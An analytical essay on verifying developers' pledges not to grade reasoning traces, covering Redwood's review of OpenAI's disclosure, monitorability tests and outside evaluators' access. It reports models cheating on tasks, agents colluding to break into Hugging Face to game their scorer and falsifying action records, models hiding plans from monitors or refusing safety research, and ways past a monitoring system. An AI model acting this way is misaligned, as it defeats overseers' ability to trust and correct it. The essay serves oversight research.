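Redwood thought OpenAI had plausibly used so much reinforcement learning that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of it would exceed the amount in almost any study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. The base model was also more capable than those in the studies. The argument is stronger for the 1% case than for the rare-mention scenario, where the corrected arithmetic leaves a tenth as much training. The correction makes a large effect less likely in that scenario but doesn't rule one out, because outsiders don't know the size of the run and the figure of ten trillion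 tokens could be far off.

Redwood also had to assume how weak pressure on the trace adds up over training. It estimated that if the trace causes one ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as all causes combined, training on a million episodes changes the trace about as much as training on 100 episodes in which the trace alone determined the reward. The simplest reinforcement learning methods behave this way when each update is small, because random variation in the rewards pushes the model in different directions and partly cancels out, while a small but consistent penalty accumulates. Redwood knew of no strong evidence against this rule but said that the teams training frontier models probably know much more about it.

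A reader who knew the size of the run and a limit on the grader's reaction could estimate the greatest pressure that the traces might have received and compare it with published experiments. OpenAI's post does not give the size of the run, which Redwood called the most important missing fact. Redwood explained that OpenAI left it out because the scale of its training is commercially sensitive, and noted that the people who wrote the post definitely know the number.

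OpenAI partly addressed the problem by stating that nearly all of its experiments had applied training pressure to more samples than the accident had. Readers can therefore compare the scale of the accident with that of the experiments without knowing the accident's total. Redwood found the experiments compelling for the properties they measured, but objected that traces may lose some properties much faster than others, so a result about confident language may not apply to rare admissions of bad motives.

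The company could give the total to a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement, who could do the calculation and publish only the conclusion. The public would have to trust the company's number and the reviewer's calculation, but not the company's own judgement of what the number implies. METR already works on similar terms. In the report on its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it argued that companies should be able to give outside evaluators technical details in confidence (METR, 2026).

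### Three standards for reading a company's evidence

Redwood found that its verdict on the post depended heavily on what it assumed about the information OpenAI had left out. It described three ways readers could handle such gaps.

A charitable reader assumes that the missing facts would mostly support OpenAI, and so would find the company's post very reasonable. When staff say a scenario is unlikely but cannot explain why, this reader assumes they have a good reason.

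A more careful reader can ignore any claim made without evidence. Redwood mostly did this, so its 80% figure does not depend on giving OpenAI the benefit of the doubt about the missing reasons. The post looks somewhat worse when read this way, because in several places OpenAI relies on evidence it does not share to say that something is fine.

Redwood wrote that OpenAI's post is "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes the company chose what to report in order to persuade people that monitorability was unharmed. OpenAI decided which alternative instructions to give the graders, which properties to measure in its experiments and which model to retrain, so it could have tried several versions of each test and published the ones with reassuring results. Redwood did not accuse OpenAI of this, but said the company would have to share more information for readers to rely less on trusting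 it.

Even the harshest of these standards addresses only selective reporting, but a company could also publish false figures. A reviewer could prevent much of the selective reporting by choosing the tests before anyone had seen the results and requiring the company to publish every result. To rule out false figures, the reviewer would need the stored grader inputs and some assurance that they came from the real training run.

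Someone deciding whether to worry about GPT-5.4 can reasonably trust the post somewhat, especially since OpenAI volunteered the bad news. Verifying a pledge calls for a stricter standard, because the check is most valuable when a company has something to hide, and a verifier can't assume the company will always be so forthcoming.

### What Redwood could and could not check

Redwood's review improved the public evidence. When Redwood wrote its first version, it struggled to evaluate key claims because OpenAI's draft post lacked crucial information. After the two discussed the draft in detail, OpenAI added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions and changed the post in response to its main criticisms. An outsider who first saw the post on publication day could have made the same criticisms but would have been less likely to get the missing facts. However, readers see only the corrected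 version, and Redwood doesn't list the changes, so readers can't tell how much of the evidence OpenAI would have published on its own.

Redwood worked from the post and conversations with OpenAI staff. Its review doesn't mention inspecting the training system, the detector or the episodes. Redwood could find gaps in OpenAI's reasoning, but it had to trust the figures, including the 1.5%. OpenAI had no duty to show anyone the draft or to act on the comments. Redwood thanked the company for doing both and invited staff at other developers to send it similar documents.

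A reviewer that depends on such invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside four developers, that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions. Redwood's published criticisms suggest that a review of this kind can still be frank, but a company that disliked them could choose not to invite the reviewer again.

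Before the disclosure, outsiders also had little evidence of whether graders had seen OpenAI's traces. Redwood had praised the company for the traces' frankness, but that was a poor guide to whether they had been graded. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR again listed refraining from training against traces among OpenAI's good practices. It found the model's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to evade detection, and that finding out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

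OpenAI granted some access of that kind soon afterwards. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to work with OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

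Researchers with access to internal code could in principle check which graders receive reasoning traces. This pilot instead examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents while they work, and the evaluators found several ways to bypass it. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

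## Published monitorability scores as evidence that a pledge was kept

Few outsiders will ever read a developer's training code, but they could try to judge whether it kept its pledge from the monitorability scores in its public system cards. If grading traces teaches models to leave their misbehaviour out of them, a developer that did a lot of this grading should end up with models whose traces are less useful to a monitor. The published scores roughly measure that usefulness. They are good evidence about the models, but much weaker evidence about how the developers trained them.

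### OpenAI's evaluation suite

The most detailed published tests come from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced 13 evaluations spanning 24 environments. In each evaluation, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the correct one.

In an intervention test, OpenAI changes the task, for example by adding a hint that points to one answer, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the model. A process test uses a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict from the trace something that OpenAI can measure reliably in the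 output, such as whether a program games its tests.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag. Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks and cheats on 40. The monitor flags 32 of the 40 cheating attempts and 6 of the 60 honest ones. It has caught 80% of the cheating and cleared 90% of the honest work, so the score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0, and one that flagged attempts at random, half the time, would score about 0.25.

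Intervention tests need another step because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. If the model gives the hinted answer in 6 runs without the hint and 18 runs with it, the rates are 0.2 and 0.6, and the effect of the hint is the difference, 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.6 gives two-thirds, so the hint accounts for about 12 of the 18 answers. The scoring formula uses this ratio because the monitor has no influence to find in the other six.

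Even when a hint has no effect, chance will make the second rate higher than the first on nearly half of the problems. OpenAI's original method kept all of those problems and penalized the monitor for missing an influence that did not exist, which caused the false drop in the test for deliberate underperformance. OpenAI now uses 18 of the 30 runs on each side to decide whether a problem shows a real effect, and computes the score from the other 12. It reports no score if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify. The correction is sensible, but a missing score may now be good news, and the results from December 2025 are not strictly comparable with those in later system cards.

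### What OpenAI found and released

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Scores rose as models reasoned for longer. Monitorability was very low, far below the other results, when OpenAI used a test called Scruples to look for reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

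OpenAI also tracked the scores through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. The scores rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is some evidence that ordinary training at this scale does not make traces unmonitorable, but OpenAI cautioned that it had only two data points and that much larger runs could behave differently.

OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of capability from using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and one fell well off the trend, possibly because of random variation between runs. A developer can therefore change its monitorability scores by changing the model's size or how long it reasons, and the scores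 may also vary by chance.

Guan and colleagues released the code that computes the score and most of the datasets, but not the tests that rely on private or restricted data. The released framework uses simulated model and monitor outputs to illustrate the procedure, and OpenAI does not support it. To get real results, a user has to connect a real model and a monitor and have access to the model's raw traces. For its comparison with other companies' models, OpenAI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, all of which give access to their full traces.

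### Trace controllability

Trace controllability is a model's ability to deliberately shape its own trace. A model that can do this might also be able to hide a plan from a monitor. CoT-Control tests a harmless version of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The score is the share of traces that comply.

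In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low controllability scores across frontier models, from 0.1% to 15.4%. Many models wrote in their traces that they were breaking instructions about how to reason, but kept breaking them. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised its score slightly.

By September, OpenAI's newest model followed the instruction much more often than earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when traces ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI compares traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control, so these figures are not exactly comparable with those from March.

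*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also collects results from the other two leading developers, which reported smaller changes. With the most effective prompt, Anthropic found slightly higher controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over traces of the same length than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

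A rise in controllability is not proof that a developer graded traces. During reinforcement learning, the score of one small open model in the March study fell by more than a factor of ten, while Astra's rose for reasons OpenAI is still investigating. A low score would not prove that a developer kept its pledge either. OpenAI notes that direct pressure on traces could reduce monitorability even in a model with little control over what it writes.

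### An audit of three developers

A single company's scores are hard to interpret without other companies' scores to compare them with. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers create standardised monitorability evaluations and publish the results. *Transparency Disclosures*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to specify what they should publish. The original version, presented in July at a workshop of the ICML machine learning conference, asked for outside access to raw traces and for four indicators. These were naturalness (how easily a person can follow the trace), faithfulness (whether the trace matches the computation behind the answer), detection (how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system catches) and uplift (how much better a monitor does with the trace than with the actions alone).

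The paper's audit checked the developers' latest system cards and a year of their published research on reasoning traces against these indicators. The July version covered cards published by May. An expanded November version extended the audit to mid-October and added a fifth indicator, access to traces and to facts about architecture, on which it rated all three companies "partial". It rated them on the other four as follows.

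| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Partial: its own measures of legibility | Partial: its own measures of legibility | Partial: ratings close to the scale that the paper proposes |
| Faithfulness | Partial: scores for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit | Partial: its own evaluations | Partial: separate research papers, nothing systematic in safety reports |
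| Detection | Partial: SHADE-Arena and other tests in which models try to avoid notice | Partial: average scores in ordinary conditions, separate results when models try to evade monitors | Partial: several tests, including an internal codebase and planted temptations |
| Uplift | Full: SHADE-Arena with and without the reasoning | Full: monitors that see traces, actions or both | Full: monitors that see traces, actions or both |

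The paper concludes that reporting the full set of indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each one. That is a little optimistic, since every rating except those for uplift is "partial". Anthropic's "full" rating for uplift also seems generous, because its comparison comes from one test. The companies use different tasks and definitions, so readers cannot rank them.

The paper chose its indicators by scoring 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and about ten researchers commented on the leading ones. Optimisation pressure on traces, the subject of pledges about training, received 5 for informativeness and 1 for whether an outsider could verify it. Its total was 12 out of 25, compared with 22 for outside access to traces. The paper therefore leaves out optimisation pressure and mostly recommends indicators of how monitorable the model is, whatever the cause.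 The scores reflect the judgement of two people, but I see no reason to dispute the 1 for verifiability.

### Faithful traces and useful monitors

Evidence that a trace is faithful can look like evidence that monitoring works, and vice versa. In November 2026, Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that each claim needs its own support. They illustrated this with two studies of open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect.

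Li and colleagues had models analyse code for security flaws. In one model, they suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is some evidence that the written reasoning was connected to the computation behind the answer. But a jury of three language models could not reliably judge the same model's analyses, although it was given the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. It assigned the right label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claimed memory error that human reviewers rejected as technically wrong.

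The other study gave models hints attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism inside the model. A rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success did not show that the trace had helped.

The samples were small, and suppressing random patterns also changed several verdicts. Checking a technical analysis is harder than noticing a stated plan to cheat, so the jury might not fail at the monitoring developers care about most. The distinction does not depend on these experiments, though. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* derives two necessary conditions for successful monitoring: the trace must contain enough information about the behaviour, and the monitor must be able to extract it. Because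 of the second condition, monitoring can fail even when the trace is faithful.

An unfaithful trace can also be monitorable. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability and cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring. A good monitorability score would not confirm Anthropic's statement that nothing in Haiku 4.5's training should compromise faithfulness.

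Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should name the property and the kind of trace they examined, and mark each step of the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. Anyone who cites a good score as evidence that a developer kept its pledge would have to mark as assumed the step from what the trace looks like to how the developer trained the model.

### How rewards on outputs reach the trace

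Spillover is one reason to doubt that step. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note from the MATS mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes reinforcement learning experiments in toy environments. Penalising a property of the model's output also suppressed that property in the trace, even when it was relevant to completing the task.

Training that grades only a model's answers can also change its reasoning traces, partly because each trace influences the answer that follows it. Suppose a grader deducts one point from any answer that mentions a forbidden topic. The model mentions the topic in 40% of answers that follow a trace discussing it, and in 10% of answers that follow a trace avoiding it. The average deduction is therefore 0.4 points after the first kind of trace and 0.1 after the second, so training will favour traces that avoid the topic.

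The note presents early results, and a toy environment may exaggerate an effect that is minor in a frontier model. OpenAI's two frontier runs showed no general decline in monitorability, but they do not rule out the narrow spillover seen in the experiments, because a general score can stay flat while one topic disappears from the traces. An outsider who noticed this could not tell from the traces alone whether the developer had penalised the topic there, which would be trace grading, or only in the answers, which would not.

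### Good scores after grading, poor scores without it

The published scores for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not reveal the accidental grading that OpenAI disclosed in May 2026. In March, when OpenAI announced that it would report controllability alongside monitorability, starting with this model, it cited its "ongoing commitment" to "not applying optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". This wording is stricter than that of the April pledge, which OpenAI hedged with "aim to" and "strong". If the traces affected the grader's scores at all, OpenAI fell short of the March wording, unless the commitment covered only deliberate pressure.

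Trace grading can also raise a score, as it did when Bakker and Anwar rewarded traces for being informative. A less scrupulous developer could reward traces for scoring well on the published tests. Each test covers a single aspect of reasoning, so the score could rise while the model learned to leave out of its traces something no test covers, such as a goal of gaining power.

Astra is the opposite case. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in its monitorability but said it was "fairly confident" that there were no significant direct grading pressures on its traces. Outsiders can't verify this, but it is plausible, because a model that writes shorter traces gives a monitor less to read even if graders never saw the traces.

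A low score is sometimes due to the monitor's mistakes. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than Astra mostly because the monitor missed two confusing cases. Scores also become less reliable as models behave better, because a model that rarely cheats provides few examples for testing whether the monitor catches cheating.

A fall in a monitorability score should change an outsider's mind only a little. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer graded its model's reasoning traces, and believes that scores fall for 60% of models with graded traces and 40% of the others. After seeing a fall, the outsider should raise the 10% to about 14%. I made these numbers up. Nobody outside the companies can supply real ones, because the public knows whether traces were graded for only a few models.

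*Transparency Disclosures* recommends that developers report faithfulness before and after post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. These reports would show when a decline occurred, but not whether rewards on traces or rewards on outputs had caused it. Only a developer can separate the two causes, because doing so requires repeating the training, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant.

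### Who can repeat the tests

Even as a measure of the finished model, a published score depends on choices the developer makes. More capable monitors generally do better, so a company could hide a decline in the monitorability of its traces by upgrading the monitor between models. OpenAI avoided this by scoring Astra and its predecessor with the same monitor. A company could also raise its headline figure by choosing a longer reasoning setting. OpenAI's plots of scores against trace length make this easier to spot, but *Transparency Disclosures* found no standard setup that would stop a developer from choosing the settings that favor it.

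Models may also recognise when they are being tested. The Astra system card includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model for deception and sabotage. Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo was not testing monitorability, but the same problem could affect monitorability tests. A model that suspects a test may behave well and leave the monitor little to catch, or it may explain itself more fully than usual. The percentages count only suspicions that the model wrote down, so less informative traces would make the problem look smaller.

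Outsiders who see only summaries of traces cannot check any of this. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A test that used summaries would therefore partly measure the program that wrote them. Outsiders can still test a monitor that reads only actions and outputs, but they cannot measure how much reading the trace would improve it.

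Professional evaluators face the same obstacle. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo compared Astra's rates of suspected testing with those of GPT-5.5, rather than the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, because it lacked access to Sol's traces.

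## METR's access to raw traces and to facts about training

METR has had far more time inside AI developers than the three days Apollo spent with Astra. Since August 2025 it has read the reasoning traces of several models, questioned staff and sent researchers to work on developers' premises. But to find out whether a developer had trained on its models' traces, METR mostly had to ask the developer and decide how far to believe the answer.

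### What developers told METR

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It had AI models review GPT-5's reasoning traces, which exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The traces would be much weaker evidence for that conclusion if training had taught GPT-5 to keep plans to underperform out of them. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the monitoring results were not misleading.

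The public can't read those answers in full. METR's Lucas Sato wrote on LessWrong that the published report omitted the checklist's exact wording and some longer extracts from traces, but that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions. METR used a similar checklist in its review of Claude Opus 4 and learned from follow-up questions about the pressure on that model's traces. It chose the items because it expected its assessment to depend on them, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers either.

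For its next review of an Anthropic risk report, this one on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, some of them about training. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for rewards that encourage a model to seek power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had checked that the unscanned environments did not look more worrying than the rest, so METR downgraded its objection. Anthropic also admitted to methodological problems in its SHADE-Arena experiments. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that this slightly raised its expectation of finding uncaught problems in the company's other experiments.

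METR published that review on 12 March 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed the larger of its two training errors, which had affected Opus 4.6. If Anthropic's staff had not yet found the error in March, they could not have told METR about it, however honestly they answered.

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR questioned Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that monitoring the reasoning of their most capable models was likely to work, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence. METR concluded from information the companies provided about architecture that none of these models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them down. It also measured how well models did on four benchmarks without reasoning, which partly tests that conclusion. On training, METR had the companies' statements that they "did not intentionally train AI reasoning to look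 legible".

Those statements cover less than they seem to. The word "intentionally" excludes accidents such as those Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that spring. A company that penalised traces for mentioning cheating could also truthfully say that it had not trained them to look legible. Still, Google and Meta have made no public pledge about trace grading, and their statements to METR at least put some information about their past training on record.

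In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the raw traces of GPT-5.6 Sol and updated answers to the questionnaire from the *Frontier Risk Report*. The model cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. METR estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

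### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

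For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

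OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence to the contrary. METR also tested whether the set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The test was possible because METR had two records of the same events. An auditor of a training run could try something similar, for example by checking the developer's index of episodes against its stored grader inputs.

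The traces were most useful for establishing motive. METR concluded that the agents, which were working on a set of hacking tasks, had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that would score them worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and their traces showed them looking for a way to fool that program. Someone looking only at their actions might have assumed that they broke in to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

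At least 20% of the agents considered falsifying the record of their actions so that the scorer would think they had succeeded legitimately, and about 7% managed it in small tests. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggested that they might have learned not to worry about scorers reading their traces because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them.

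This is weak evidence that OpenAI kept its pledge. METR offered the explanation as one possibility, and said the agents might instead have got the idea from the benchmark's paper or from general knowledge of how such scorers work. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so their habits are little evidence of how OpenAI trained its products. A small amount of accidental trace grading might also have left those habits unchanged.

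METR reported several limits. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Most transcripts were missing a little activity. The researchers could not run the internal research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

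The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but METR could not pursue this. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR had proposed a broader kind of investigation in July. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to the reinforcement learning runs that had reinforced it, which could take weeks or months. Investigators would probably need many of the records that could show whether graders had seen the traces.

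### Six levels of access

An evaluator's access determines which kinds of pledge it can test. More revealing access usually costs the developer more in trade secrets.

| Access | What an evaluator can test | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of traces | No pledge directly | Very little |
| Raw traces of the finished model | Outcome pledges, by repeating the monitorability tests | Reasoning that a rival could use to train its own model |
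| Traces from training | Outcomes over time, with clues about the process | The tasks on which the company trains |
| Reward code and logs | Process pledges | How the company scores its models |
| Interviews with staff | Whether the company tried to keep a process pledge | Anything the staff know and are willing to tell |
| A permanent place inside the company | Process pledges while training is under way, and architecture pledges if the terms allow | Potentially everything, including plans |

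Developers guard even short extracts from raw traces. METR's private report to OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack contained more than 100 extracts, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others.

Traces from training would help an evaluator investigate Redwood Research's worry that a model might learn to stop mentioning bad goals. Suppose a model mentions such a goal in 0.1% of its episodes early in a run. A random sample of 10,000 early episodes would contain about ten mentions. If the rate stayed the same, a random sample of 10,000 late episodes would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none, so finding none would be strong evidence that the rate had fallen. The evaluator still wouldn't know whether training had removed the goal or only the mention of it. Reward code and stored grader inputs would show whether a grader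 could have penalised the mention.

That material is also harder for a developer to share. When Anthropic redacted its report on Opus 4, it removed details of how it trains its models and filters their training data. METR had seen the removed text and agreed that publishing it would plausibly help competitors.

Interviews take fewer resources and can reveal whether anyone was responsible for keeping traces away from graders, which matters for a promise worded as an aim. However, they can't reveal errors that staff don't know about.

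An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets also becomes a target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping their records on their own premises, but the evaluator is then limited to the tools and data they provide.

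Apollo had raw traces of a nearly finished model when it tested Astra, much as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also tested Anthropic's models. In a passage METR quotes, Anthropic wrote that models before Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the Institute's tests. The Institute could have observed those refusals without raw traces or any facts about training.

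### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said these evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. An evaluator with this access could check a promise about training without relying on the company's account.

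Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Whether METR can read reward code and stored traces therefore depends on what the risk assessment teams can see. Those teams probably see some of this material, since Anthropic's risk report gave the share of episodes in which reward code had access to traces.

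Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot access model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. METR's staff at Anthropic may therefore be able to check a process pledge but not an architecture pledge. However, Anthropic had given METR enough information about architecture earlier in the year to support a conclusion about serial reasoning, so the company can evidently answer some architecture questions confidentially.

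OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms, which thezvi quotes, give Apollo a team of six for four months to assess four claims. One claim is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions. Another is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo will see selected saved versions of models, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. Both claims would be in doubt if graders had penalised models for writing about subversion, so Apollo has good reason to ask about trace grading.

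METR's first assessment concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will have saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and evaluation, and records from the monitoring system. It sets its own priorities within those limits, so it could look for changes in what the model writes as training progresses. In its general description of the program, OpenAI lists source code among the materials it provides, "based on what each evaluation needs", but does not specifically promise reward code to METR or Apollo.

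The other two assignments have less to do with the pledge. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, while Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell well short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages and can talk to only some of the staff. None of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo or METR might discover that a grader had read the traces, but neither has an assignment to audit the monitorability pledge.

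### Payment, publication and withdrawal

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though it says it takes free access and tokens from developers. It used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in the Hugging Face investigation. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses. It can see their confidential material only with their permission.

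Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which is also its commercial partner. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, and it would have more to lose than METR from an unwelcome finding.

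Control over publication has varied by project. The confidentiality agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could state whether important material was missing. METR changed some of that report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback but stood by its conclusions.

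The negotiations over embedded evaluators began with stricter demands. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Both companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

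The terms Anthropic announced ten days later were better for METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish. One such evaluator is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of a risk report.

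OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a grader had been reading traces. Without records to prove it, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the breach. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's account.

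All of this access is voluntary, and a company can decline to renew it. As with its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that concern for its relations with developers had affected judgement calls in drafting and redacting the Hugging Face report. However, criticism has not always led developers to withhold access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access.

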